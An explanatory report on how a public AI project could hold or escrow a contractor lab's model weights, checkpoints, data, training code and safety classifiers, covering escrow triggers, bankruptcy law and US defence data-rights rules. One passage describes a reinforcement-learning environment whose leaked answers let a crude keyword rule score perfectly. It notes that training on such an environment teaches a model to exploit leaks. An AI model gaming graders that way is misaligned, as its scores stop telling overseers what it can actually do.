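# Escrow and government custody of AI model weights and training code

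## What would have to be held for a contractor lab to be replaceable

Escrow and government custody both keep a copy of an AI model, and the means of developing it further, outside the company that built it. A government needs them when it pays a private company to develop AI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, sets out a plan in which a coalition of democratic countries would contract out the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work, more cheaply than people can) to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The members would vote on which company to hire and vote again a few years later, but the second vote would mean little unless another company could take over the work.

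Suppose a public project, meaning a government or intergovernmental body that funds and oversees the work, has used the same contractor lab for four years and now wants to replace it, perhaps because the lab has tripled its price or stopped reporting safety problems. The project's staff have used the model every day through the lab's servers, but nobody outside the lab has ever had a copy. The lab also has the code, data and practice tasks it would use to train the next model. The project can end the contract, but the successor (the company or public body that takes over) would have to start with whatever it already had.

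### The parts of a frontier model

The core of a modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. Anyone with the weights and the code to run them can use the model and fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples).

Many companies publish their weights, so it is fairly well known what an outsider can do with weights alone. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a small model cheaply, says these "open-weight" releases are enough to evaluate and deploy a model, but not to reconstruct the run that produced it. An "open-recipe" release adds the data, the code and detailed settings. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audited 41 model entries along similar lines and classed 27 as open weights, with limited access to anything else, and 14 as reproducible. Much like someone who downloads one of those 27, a public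 project that secured only the weights could keep using the current model but would be poorly placed to make the next one.

| Part | What a successor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model and fine-tune it |
| Full checkpoint | Resume a training run from the point where it stopped |
| Tokenizer and inference code | Turn text into the model's input, and serve users |
| Training code and settings | Load the checkpoint and start new runs |
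| Data and data-mixing recipe | Repeat the last training run or plan a better one |
| Reinforcement-learning environments and graders | Go on training the model in particular skills |
| Safety classifiers | Offer the model to the public under the same limits |
| Evaluations | Check that a changed or rebuilt model is as good and as safe as the old one |
| Run logs | See what went wrong in earlier runs and how the lab fixed it |

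A full checkpoint, the saved state of a training run, holds much more than the weights. The optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights, stores two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients (the changes that would reduce the model's error) and one of their squares. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training system of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab, also saves step counters, the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator, the configuration and a list of the data. These additional items take up about 40 MB of a checkpoint of about 2 TB, yet without them a successor lab would not know which data the model had already seen.

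*DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats the optimizer's numbers as essential for restarting training, and *LLMTailor* (2026) warns of large spikes or noisy updates if a checkpoint omits them. Both points apply to continuing the same run. A successor with only the weights can still start a fresh optimizer, as people who fine-tune open-weight models routinely do, and accept a period of unstable training while the optimizer's averages build up again.

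It is also easy to save the wrong files. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of further training on a Qwen model, describes two kinds of save from one run, one of 923 GB for resuming training and one of about 225 GB of weights for serving users. The larger save goes to the training machine's local disk, so it is lost if someone replaces the machine. It also leaves out a large table that doesn't change during training but must already be in memory when the run resumes, so someone who copied that save would have an incomplete model.

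Labs often keep a master copy of the weights at full precision and use a rounded copy to generate the practice answers during training. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) found that the master could score 30 points below the rounded copy at one checkpoint and match it 50 steps later. A successor taking over such a run would want both copies.

The tokenizer cuts text into fragments, called tokens, and gives each a number. It is small, but the weights are useless with a different numbering. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss public model whose vocabulary has 266,440 entries, more than half of them codes for pieces of images and sound. The conventions for running a model matter too. In the model card for *Kimi K3*, a large Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot AI tells developers to send the model's earlier reasoning back to it at every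 turn, because the company trained it that way.

Training code for a serious model is rarely one program. Xu and colleagues list fourteen repositories for Apertus, including a modified version of Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework. The code must also match the checkpoint, which in the system that Tao and colleagues describe means using the same name, shape and order for every array. If they match, a new team should be able to resume training on a different number or arrangement of chips. This matters a lot to a successor with its own data centre, but the paper reports no measured test of such a restart. Code is also no substitute for weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) came with public recipes for 48 runs whose weights the researchers did not release, so anyone who wants those models has to train them again, which for a frontier model would mean paying for the run twice.

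The escrow would also have to hold the training data, and the choice of which text to use can matter as much as the text itself. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute, distinguishes the mix, which is the text the model actually trained on, from the larger pool it was drawn from. The main mix has 6 trillion tokens and its pool has 9 trillion. For a later stage on specially curated material, the researchers chose 100 billion tokens from a pool of 2 trillion. A successor lab with only the mixes could repeat the run, but it would need the pools to choose differently. It would also need the schedule for changing the mix during training. *Motif 3* (2026) describes expanding the pool to 57 datasets and adjusting the proportions step by step over 12.5 trillion tokens. About 70% of that corpus came from data NVIDIA had already published, so an outsider could download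 most of the text and still lack the schedule.

Labs then train their models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader, often an ordinary program, scores each attempt. The tasks and grader make up an environment. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a small one, in which the model receives the settings and logs of a broken training job and has to name the fault and correct the settings. A program works out the right answers and awards partial credit. In an early version, information attached to the prompt leaked the answers, and a crude keyword rule got a perfect score of 1.000. After repairs, the same rule scored 0.296. A successor that inherited the early version would train its model to look for leaks. Large developers need many such environments. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists ones for terminal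 use, office work, software engineering, search, mathematics, safety and other areas in a single stage of training.

Safety classifiers are easy to overlook because users experience them as part of the model. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organisations, both on the same underlying model. When Fable 5's classifiers, which are separate AI systems, detect requests touching on cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A government holding only Fable 5's weights would in effect have Mythos 5, or something even less guarded. To offer the public product, it would also need the classifiers, the code that redirects requests and the weights of Opus 4.8. It would need current versions of these, since safeguards change after launch.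 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a later revision of Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false alarms.

### How large the deposit is

The deposit is all the material a lab hands over for safekeeping. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 2 TB of weights, which fit on an ordinary laptop drive.

The full training state is six to eight times larger than the weights alone. Tao and colleagues save three four-byte numbers per parameter (the weight and the optimizer's two averages), which comes to 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB for a trillion parameters. *TierCheck* (2026) counts 14 bytes because it includes a two-byte working copy of the weights. A system that also saves the current gradients at two bytes each needs 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 TB. Sending 16 TB over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would still take less than four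 hours.

Real models are consistent with this arithmetic. The 2 TB checkpoint that Tao and colleagues itemise is for a model with 166.7 billion parameters, or 12 bytes per parameter. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its download is only 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) because Moonshot stores each weight in about half a byte.

Training data takes far more room than weights and checkpoints. At roughly four bytes per token, the 9-trillion-token pool for Olmo 3 comes to about 36 TB of cleaned text. Raw web crawls, images and video run to petabytes, or thousands of terabytes. A lab could hand over weights and a full checkpoint every week without much trouble, but regularly copying the whole data store would be much harder. Labs will be tempted to deposit a list of the data instead, which is useful only while the successor can still get everything on it.

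### Files, rights and ability

When officials say a government "has" a model, they may mean that it possesses the files, has the legal right to use and share them, or has the people and machines to work with them. A government can easily have one of these without the others.

Any ministry can download Kimi K3, for example, but Willison points out that its licence requires a separate agreement with Moonshot before commercial use by any company that sells access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. If a ministry gave its copy to a large cloud company to run as a paid service, the company could not lawfully do so until it had that agreement. Training data raises the same difficulty. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model trained partly on a commercially licensed corpus that its developers cannot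 pass on, so a successor would have to negotiate its own licence.

Public law can also prohibit what the contract allows. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, barring access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had built both models and was running them, but it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended them for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. A foreign state with a copy of an American model on its own servers could face a similar order.

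Rights without files are just as possible. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the international organisation would own the intellectual property in the models it paid for. If the treaty stopped there, and the only copies sat on the contractor's servers, the organisation would own something it could not open without the contractor's help or a court order. (Forethought does propose separate arrangements for the weights.)

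Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre trained the first Apertus models from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, without a frontier lab's files or any licence to use them, then extended the models to images and sound. The larger model has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of Kimi K3's total, so this shows competence in a public body but doesn't show that the same body could take over a frontier model. Most governments would probably have the opposite problem, with the files and rights but nobody able to use them. This is partly because of money, since *Puro-2B* notes that even a fully reproducible training pipeline can cost too much for a small group to rerun, and partly because some of the necessary know-how isn't in any file.

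### Who might hold it

Ordinary software procurement already has an arrangement for this, called escrow. *Source code escrow*, guidance from Virginia's state IT agency (VITA), describes three roles. The supplier, or depositor, hands over the source code and must keep the deposit up to date. A specialist third party, the agent, stores it. The customer, or beneficiary, receives the code only if an agreed event, called a release trigger, occurs.

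Supporters of neutral escrow would apply this arrangement to AI, with the contractor lab as depositor and the public project as beneficiary. Those who favour public ownership and custody think a conditional claim is too weak, and want the government to own the model and keep its own working copy from the start. Advocates of shared custody worry about a single government having a working copy. They would encrypt the weights and divide control among several states, as in Forethought's plan, so that no single state could open the file alone. Others would leave the weights with the contractor and keep several labs under contract, so that if the project became dissatisfied with one lab, it could move its work to another lab's model without needing the first lab's files.

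## The case for neutral escrow with release triggers

A software company usually gives its customers a program they can run but keeps the source code, the human-readable version a programmer would need to change it. According to a guide to UK practice by the law firm Pinsent Masons, companies do this because secrecy makes the program harder to copy and means customers must come back for fixes and upgrades, which often bring in more money than the original licence. A customer whose business depends on the program is therefore in trouble if the company fails or stops maintaining it.

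Escrow is a compromise between supplier and customer. Baldia's practice note for lawyers, *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, describes a supplier who fears that customers will leak or misuse the code, and a customer who fears being unable to maintain the software if the supplier defaults. Under escrow, the customer gets the supplier's secrets only if the supplier stops doing its job. The argument carries over to AI quite well. A contractor lab's weights and training methods are most of what it has to sell, so it should be more willing to work for a public project whose staff can't ordinarily open the files.

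VITA tells Virginia's agencies that escrow gives them significant protection but that they should expect suppliers to challenge it. Pinsent Masons doubts that Microsoft would ever agree to escrow for off-the-shelf products, but thinks a company is more likely to accept it when writing bespoke software or earning large fees from one customer. A public project that paid for years of frontier development would meet both conditions.

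### From signature to release

In a three-party agreement, the customer signs alongside the supplier and the agent, and can enforce the terms against both. Only the supplier and agent sign a two-party agreement, and SCL's *Investing in business continuity* (2000), an article by two Baker & McKenzie lawyers, warns that the customer may have difficulty enforcing it.

The supplier then has 20 business days to make the first deposit under Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021), a commercial agent's standard form for hosted software. Along with the files, the supplier must hand over passwords and encryption keys, a description of the tools needed to rebuild the product, and the names of the people who understand it. A contractor lab would have to name the engineers who ran the training.

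Escrow London's form requires an updated copy with each product release, while Baldia gives the example of updates every 60 days for custom software still in development. The SCL article recommends keeping the previous version as well, in case the latest one has errors. For a contractor lab, a fixed timetable seems better than waiting for releases, because a lab can train for months without releasing anything and a deposit loses value as it ages. The customer can also pay for a verification test, in which the agent checks whether the deposit is complete and works.

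If the customer believes a release trigger has occurred, one of its officers sends the agent a sworn statement of the facts, and the agent forwards it to the supplier. Under Escrow London's form, the supplier has ten business days to reply with a certificate stating that the event did not happen or that it has fixed the problem. (Baldia gives 30 days as the usual period.) If the supplier does not reply, the agent releases the deposit within another ten business days. If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the files until the two sides agree or an arbitrator decides.

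The supplier can object with one signed page, and the agent has no duty to check whether the objection is true. The arbitration is at least narrow, since a single arbitrator reads written submissions, without a hearing, and decides only whether the trigger occurred. The loser pays the arbitrator's fees, but the form sets no deadline for the ruling.

Agents also take on very little risk. Escrow London caps its total liability at one year's escrow fees and can resign for any reason on 60 days' notice. Once the agreement ends, the company offers the files back to the supplier for 60 days and may then destroy them. This may be tolerable for accounting software, but a public project with a frontier model in escrow would want a replacement agent arranged in advance and a much higher cap. The project should probably pay the fees too, because the agent can refuse to release anything until it is paid,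 and VITA points out that a bankrupt supplier may stop paying.

After release, Escrow London's form lets the customer use the material "for the sole purpose of continuing the benefits" of the original service. The customer can sublicense that right, so it could hire another company to keep the model running. But the old lab would have a good argument that the licence doesn't cover training the next model, which goes well beyond continuing a service. Baldia advises customers to ask for the right to modify the material and create new works from it, and advises suppliers to limit customers to maintenance for internal purposes. A public project needs the broader rights Baldia recommends for customers, along with an express right to pass everything to one of the lab's competitors.

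### What can trigger a release

Most triggers fall into six groups.

| Trigger | What the customer has to show | Does it cover a planned change of contractor? |
|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | A bankruptcy filing or the appointment of a receiver | No |
| Failure to support | A serious failure to maintain the product, not fixed in time | No |
| Discontinued product | The supplier has stopped selling or maintaining it | Only if the lab happens to drop the model |
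| Breach | The supplier broke another important promise | No |
| Change of control | A sale of the company or of its rights in the product | No |
| Termination by the customer | A notice ending the contract | Yes, but standard forms leave it out |

The wording of each trigger is open to negotiation. VITA would let an agency claim the code if the supplier fails to perform "any obligation" or shows signs of financial instability. Baldia advises suppliers to accept only "material" breaches that affect the customer's use of the software, and to insist on time to fix them, usually 30 days. The SCL article suggests earlier triggers customers could ask for, such as the loss of key engineers or a cash balance below an agreed figure.

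Objective triggers work more reliably than triggers that depend on fault, mainly because the escrow agent will not decide who is right. A supplier that wants to delay can nearly always argue that its support was adequate or that a failure wasn't "material", and the agent will keep the files until the dispute is resolved. A bankruptcy filing is much harder to deny because it is a dated public record that an arbitrator can check in minutes.

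Escrow London's form lets the supplier object to any trigger, so a customer who wants a quick release has to limit that right. The SCL article proposes allowing objections only where there is a genuine dispute or a reasonable basis for one. The form's bankruptcy trigger can also be slow. If creditors file the case and the supplier contests it, the trigger doesn't apply until the case has gone 60 days without being dismissed.

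None of this helps much when a lab is healthy and has kept all its promises. A public project might still want to replace the lab because a competitor has offered a better model or a lower price. Escrow London's list of triggers doesn't cover that situation, and the form also ends the customer's escrow rights when the main contract ends. Baldia reports that agents' forms usually terminate as soon as the main contract does, after which the deposit goes back to the supplier. The project would then lose its claim to the files when the lab's successor needed them.

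Suppliers have good reason to limit release to cases where they fail. They agreed to protect the customer against that risk, and a customer who could also get the source code by leaving would in effect have bought it. A public project can negotiate a different trigger and still use a neutral agent, but it should expect to pay for the change.

### Bankruptcy and AI assets

In a US bankruptcy, the trustee can reject contracts under which both sides still have obligations. A customer could once lose a software licence that way. Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009) explains that Congress added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code in 1988 to protect licensees.

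When the trustee rejects a licence, the statute, reproduced in Cooley's *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2008), lets the customer either treat the contract as over or keep its rights for the rest of the term and any extension to which it is entitled. A customer that keeps its rights must go on paying royalties and can't deduct its losses from them. In return, the trustee must hand over whatever material the contract promised, and must not interfere if the customer has a right to get the material from another party. That party can be an escrow agent, as long as the escrow agreement is supplementary to the licence, so Escrow London's form states that it is.

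The bankrupt company does no further work for the customer, so support stops and training would too. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, advises customers to list support fees separately from licence fees, because they may otherwise have to keep paying for support that nobody provides. The customer's retained rights are frozen as they stood just before the filing, and according to FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use*, they don't cover anything the company creates later. If a lab filed for bankruptcy in March and finished a better model in May, section 365(n) would give the public project no claim to the May model.

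The section's coverage of weights is less certain. The 1988 Act, available from GovInfo, defines intellectual property as a list that includes trade secrets, patented inventions and copyrighted works, but only as far as other law protects them. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a law firm's analysis, treats weights mainly as trade secrets and concludes that a licence to secret weights probably qualifies. A contract for access to a model may not qualify. Most customers of frontier labs have only access, so a public project should insist on a licence to the weights and training code from the start, even if it can't open the files until release. Trade-secret status also depends on the company taking reasonable care to keep the secret. A failing company may neglect this as it cuts security staff, and a leak could weaken its customer's rights as well as its own.

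No court has settled these points. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) found virtually no bankruptcy cases about AI assets. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, 2026) covers companies that fine-tune someone else's model or pay for access to one. It deliberately leaves out companies that develop and offer their own models, as a contractor lab would. Its point that bankruptcy doesn't enlarge what a company owned still applies, so bankruptcy wouldn't free any training data that the lab had only licensed.

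The best-known failure so far is Builder.ai, a British startup that sold AI-assisted app development and was once worth about $1.5 billion. In May 2025, a lender took $37 million from its accounts and left it with $5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025) reported that it filed for bankruptcy in the US on 2 June. The National (2025) quoted a LinkedIn commenter who asked what the company was doing to get customers the code for finished apps they had paid for. Codekeeper, which sells escrow and so has an interest in the story, writes that clients' apps went offline and their data disappeared.

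The Stack (2025) crudely estimated that Builder.ai had been spending over $500,000 a day. At that rate, $5 million would last about ten days. An undisputed release under Escrow London's form can take 20 business days, so a customer who waited for the insolvency might well have received the files after the money ran out. In principle, layoffs could have triggered a release earlier. Builder.ai had cut 220 of its 770 staff a month before the announcement, and Baldia's list of common triggers includes large layoffs among the people who develop or support the product.

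Builder.ai is of little use as a legal precedent. Baker Donelson and Morgan Lewis both conclude that the case was mostly about alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about AI, and that it did little to establish how a court would treat weights. Baker Donelson says that escrow that releases weights on insolvency is gaining traction, but gives no examples.

### Can escrow work for a hosted model?

Escrow was developed for software that customers installed on their own machines. If the supplier failed, the program kept running, and someone else could use the source code to repair it. A hosted model stops when the supplier's servers stop, and releasing the source code will not restore service the same day.

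Escrow agents have responded by putting more into the deposit. Under Escrow London's hosted-service form, the supplier hands over the passwords and keys to its cloud accounts as well as the source code and system images. It also regularly copies the customer's database to a server the agent maintains. On release, the customer can take over the accounts or copy their contents into its own. For a small company that runs one product for a few business customers, this is a fairly good solution.

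This arrangement would be harder to use with a frontier lab. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and no lab could promise one customer control of the accounts that serve everyone else. Escrow London's form also makes access subject to the cloud provider's terms and, where required, its consent.

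A public project could avoid most of this by renting its own cloud account and having the lab run the project's model there, separately from the lab's other business. Releasing the keys would then affect nobody else, and the project would already be a paying customer of the cloud provider. This would keep the existing model in service, but a successor would need many more chips, and probably different software, to train a new one.

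### The interruption of Claude Fable 5

The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a useful test of escrow because customers suddenly lost access even though the supplier was not failing and was willing to serve them. The order reached Anthropic on 12 June, and access returned on 1 July.

The suspension would not have met any of the ordinary triggers. Anthropic was solvent, had not changed hands and had not discontinued the models, and it promised that day to restore access as soon as possible. The triggers for failure to support and breach depend on what the main contract requires, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to suspend a service that it reasonably believes the law prohibits, without liability for the customer's losses. ConductAtlas' *Service Suspension Without Liability*, a record of the terms captured on 11 May, shows that the suspension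 clause predates the order. Customers could terminate, but under a standard escrow form doing so would have ended their claim to the deposit.

The timing would also have defeated them. Escrow London's form gives a supplier ten business days to fix a failure of support. Excluding the Juneteenth holiday, a notice received on Monday 15 June would have given the supplier until 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls. The supplier's time to object would only then have begun.

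A broader trigger could have covered the interruption. The SCL article's list of triggers includes a force majeure event (one outside the parties' control) that lasts for a set period. But the agent would then have faced the same ban on access by foreign nationals, which applied inside and outside the United States, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. An agent in Atlanta that sent the weights to a foreign public project would very likely have broken the ban, and Escrow London's form excuses the agent from any release that the law forbids. A US agency with only American staff might have had a better case.

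*What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI* (Jordaan, 2026) nevertheless presents escrow as protection against this kind of shutdown. The article comes from Codekeeper and promotes its service, which makes daily copies of a customer's models, prompts, workflows and settings. Those copies would help a customer move its own work to another model. They wouldn't include Fable 5's weights, because Anthropic's terms give customers no rights in them. Jordaan gives no example of a frontier lab depositing its weights, and concedes that an escrow clause is only as useful as the material that the supplier has deposited and someone has tested.

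Law firms gave more modest advice. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) says most AI contracts permit suspension for regulatory compliance and tells customers to find out what remedies they have. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026) suggests negotiating for notice, prompt resumption, lower fees while only a weaker model is available, and a right to end the contract without penalty. These terms would reduce the harm from an interruption, but the customer would still be without the model.

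### A trigger clause for a contractor lab

A clause that covers both failure and planned replacement might read as follows in plain words:

> The agent must give the full deposit to the public project, or to a successor the project names, if (1) the lab files for bankruptcy, (2) the lab fails, for any reason, to provide the model or to make a scheduled deposit for 14 days in a row, or (3) the project gives signed notice that it has chosen another company to continue the work. After a bankruptcy filing or a replacement notice, the agent releases the deposit within 7 days, and the lab may object only that the document is not genuine. After a 14-day failure, the lab has 10 days to object. If it objects, an arbitrator rules within 21 days, and the agent releases the deposit within 7 days of a ruling for the project. If the lab does not object, the agent releases the deposit within 7 days of the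 end of the objection period. The project and its successor may run, change and further train the model. These rights survive the end of the main contract.

The table compares the longest time to release, in calendar days, under this clause and under Escrow London's form. It assumes that the customer acts at once, everyone else uses all the time allowed, and there are no public holidays.

| Event | Escrow London's form | The clause above |
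|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy filing, no objection | 28 days | 7 days |
| Refusal to perform, no objection | 42 days | 31 days |
| Refusal to perform, lab objects | 56 days, plus however long the arbitrator takes | 52 days |
| Planned recompetition | No release | 7 days |

If the lab files for bankruptcy, the project sends the escrow agent the court record and receives the files a week later. Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code should prevent the trustee from interfering, provided the court accepts that the licensed weights are intellectual property.

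Suppose the lab switches off the project's access during an argument over price. The lab will probably object that the project broke the contract first. That doesn't matter under the clause, because the arbitrator decides only whether the model was unavailable for 14 days, which should be clear from the server logs. The fixed deadline for a ruling helps more than the shorter notice periods do. The words "whatever the reason" would also cover a shutdown caused by a government order, though they could not make a forbidden release lawful.

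In a planned recompetition, the project might invite bids a year before the contract expires and choose a different lab six months later. The successor would receive the files within a week and then have nearly six months to learn how to use them while the old lab was still under contract to answer questions.

The old lab would be giving its secrets to a rival despite having done nothing wrong. Some labs would refuse to bid on those terms, and others would charge more or keep their best methods out of the project's model. The contract could limit the successor to using the files for the project's own models, and could set a release fee in advance. The fee seems more promising because it compensates the lab and discourages the project from switching for a small gain. A lab that expects to lose also has little reason to make a good final deposit, so the project should ensure the agent has a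 complete, tested deposit before it invites bids.

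## The case for public ownership and direct custody

Under an escrow clause, however carefully lawyers draft it, the public project has to wait for a release event and then satisfy the escrow agent that it happened. Under direct custody, the contractor lab sends the weights, training code and other material as it produces them, and the project keeps them on its own machines. To change labs, the project copies the files to the new lab.

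The main argument for public ownership and direct custody is that the public has already paid for the model. A government that pays for a training run has bought the resulting checkpoint. If the lab keeps the only copy, it can charge more for the next contract because no other company can continue the work the lab has already been paid for. A government that already has the files, and the right to give them to a competitor, can refuse the higher price.

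Frequent delivery should also produce better files. An escrow deposit can sit unopened for years, but project staff who load each week's delivery would notice a missing tokenizer within days, while the engineers who could supply it were still working on the contract. A lab that expected to lose the next competition could do little damage with a poor final delivery, because the project would still have the previous week's.

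The project would need a secure data centre and staff able to run a frontier model, and it would create a second copy of the model that someone could steal.

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has the most developed rules for this kind of arrangement because it pays private companies to build systems that it must then maintain for decades. These rules wouldn't bind an international AI project, but the project's lawyers could borrow from them.

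### Three kinds of licence

The department's own procurement rules are in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), but since 1 February 2026 contracting officers have had to follow a replacement text, DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*. It combines the rules for technical data with those for non-commercial software and renumbers the main clauses. Clause 252.227-7989 replaces clause 252.227-7014, DFARS's *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), though older contracts still use the old number. The new text applies until the department withdraws it or writes it into the permanent rules.

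American officials use the term "data rights" for the government's licence to use, change and share technical data and software. Both versions of the rules have three standard licences for software.

| Licence | Who paid for development | What the government may do | Could a successor continue the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | Only the government | Use it, or let anyone else use it, for any purpose | Yes, and the government could let it sell the result |
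| Government purpose rights | Both sides | Use it freely, and share it with outsiders for government work | Yes, for government work |
| Restricted rights | Only the company | Run it on one computer at a time and let support contractors repair it | No |

Government purpose rights would suit a public project well. DoD counts competitive procurement as a government purpose, so officials could give the software to a rival company and hire that company to continue the work. The rival would first have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, unless its contract already had an equivalent clause. Under the standard agreement, the rival must destroy its copies within 30 days of an agreed date, and the original contractor can sue it directly for misuse.

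The ban on commercial use normally lasts five years after the contract is signed, but the parties can agree on a different period. After that the government has unlimited rights. If a lab signed a four-year contract in January 2027, the government could let other companies use the software commercially from January 2032, a year after the contract ended.

Restricted rights would be almost useless for a frontier model. Unless the contract allows more, a restricted-rights licence lets only one terminal or processor use the program at a time. A frontier model normally runs across many chips and serves many people at once, so a government with this licence couldn't lawfully use the model that way, let alone give it to another lab.

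None of the three licences makes the government the owner. The contractor keeps every right it hasn't granted, so even where the government has unlimited rights, the lab can go on selling the same model to others. DoD can obtain ownership through a separate procedure for "special works", which a contractor creates for the government's own use. The contract can transfer the copyright and limit what the contractor does with the work afterwards. A public project that wanted to keep a dangerous model off the market would need terms of this kind. Transferring the copyright might not be enough, however, because the legal protection for weights comes mainly from trade secrecy. The contract should also transfer the trade secrets and state which copies the lab may keep.

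### Who paid for the model?

The funding test applies to the smallest part of the software that officials can practicably separate, such as a single subroutine, so one product can come with several licences.

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion of its own money on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A public project then pays $200 million to improve the model at scientific research through reinforcement learning. If the model doesn't count as commercial software, the test would probably give these results:

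| Part | Who paid | Likely licence |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights and pretraining code | The lab | Restricted rights |
| New environments, graders and training code | The project | Unlimited rights |
| Improved weights | Both | Government purpose rights |

The improved weights would have mixed funding whatever the proportions, whether the project had paid $2 million or $900 million. This favors a government that starts funding late, and it would give a lab good reason not to use its best base model for small public contracts.

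Two accounting rules affect the result. Under DFARS, costs that a company charges to its indirect pools (overheads shared across its business) count as private funding, even though the company may recover some of them through its prices to the government. But if a lab agrees to a fixed price and then overspends, the extra money doesn't count as private funding. A lab that accepted $200 million for the improvements and spent $260 million couldn't use the extra $60 million to claim that it had partly funded the new graders.

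The improved weights are the hardest part to classify. If *W* stands for the original weights and *W′* for the improved ones, then

*W′* = *W* + Δ

where Δ is the list of changes made during the publicly funded training. Some methods of fine-tuning leave *W* alone and store the changes in a separate file, called an adapter. The lab could then say that the project paid only for the adapter. The project would have unlimited rights in a file that does nothing without the original model, which would still be under restricted rights.

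If the training changed all the weights directly, the lab could try the same argument by subtracting the original weights from the improved ones. This seems weaker, because DFARS treats a program as developed once it has run successfully and testing suggests that it will do its job, and nobody can run or test a list of differences alone. But the definitions don't settle the point, so the project would do better to require the lab by contract to deliver one complete set of improved weights, with government purpose rights in all of it.

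It is unclear whether weights count as software under DFARS. Its definition of software covers programs, source code, algorithms, formulae and related material that would let someone recreate the software. It excludes a "computer database", which is a collection of recorded data that a computer can process. Weights are numbers that do nothing without a program to run them, so a lawyer could plausibly classify them as either software or a database. If they aren't software, they may be technical data, which DoD defines as recorded information of a scientific or technical nature.

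Whether weights count as software or technical data matters little if the public partly paid for them, because the funding test works in much the same way for both. The classification matters more for privately funded weights. Limited rights, the technical-data equivalent of restricted rights, have no one-computer rule, so the government could use the model throughout its own departments. It still couldn't ordinarily give the weights to a successor. A contract can avoid the dispute over classification by naming the weights, checkpoints and training data and stating the rights in each.

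Under DFARS, the government keeps its rights in the unchanged portions of software that a contractor builds into something new. This works reasonably well for code, where a company may reuse a thousand files and rewrite ten. But a lab that trains publicly funded weights for another month may change nearly every number, leaving almost no unchanged portion. A public project should therefore ask for the same rights in any model the lab trains from the project's weights, at least for the length of the contract.

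### When the model is a commercial product

All of this assumes the model is non-commercial software. Under DFARS, software is commercial if people use it for non-governmental purposes and the company has sold, leased, licensed or offered it to the public. It also counts if it will be on sale in time for delivery, or if it needs only minor modification to meet the government's requirements. A frontier lab would probably say its main model easily qualifies.

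The government's rights then no longer depend on the funding test. DoD tells officials to buy commercial software under the licence the public normally gets, unless that licence conflicts with procurement law or doesn't meet their needs. For most frontier models, that licence covers access but not the weights. Officials can ask for more, but the company doesn't have to agree.

Paying for improvements may not change this. A modification is minor if it doesn't significantly alter the software's non-governmental purpose, or if companies customarily provide that type of modification in the commercial marketplace. Labs already fine-tune models for business customers, so a lab could take $200 million to fine-tune its model for a public project and still describe the result as commercial. Officials could require documentation of the modifications they paid for, but they would have no automatic right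 to the modified weights.

The rules favour the government more on hardware. If DoD pays to modify a commercial aircraft part, the ordinary funding test applies to the technical data for the portion it paid for. DoD expressly excludes commercial software from this arrangement. So the most advanced US rules could leave a public project with very little if it pays to improve a model that the lab already sells, which is the most likely case.

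### Getting the files delivered

Even unlimited rights are of little use if officials forget to list the final checkpoint among the deliverables and the lab keeps the only copy.

DoD requires contracting officers to specify what the contractor must deliver, when, and how they will decide whether to accept it. They should also price each item separately where practicable. If technical data, including software manuals, is incomplete or faulty, the standard clause lets them withhold up to 10% of the contract price. If the software itself is faulty, they must either refuse to accept it until the contractor corrects it or negotiate a lower price. A public project could extend the 10% rule to weights and checkpoints, which would give the lab a strong reason to deliver ones that work.

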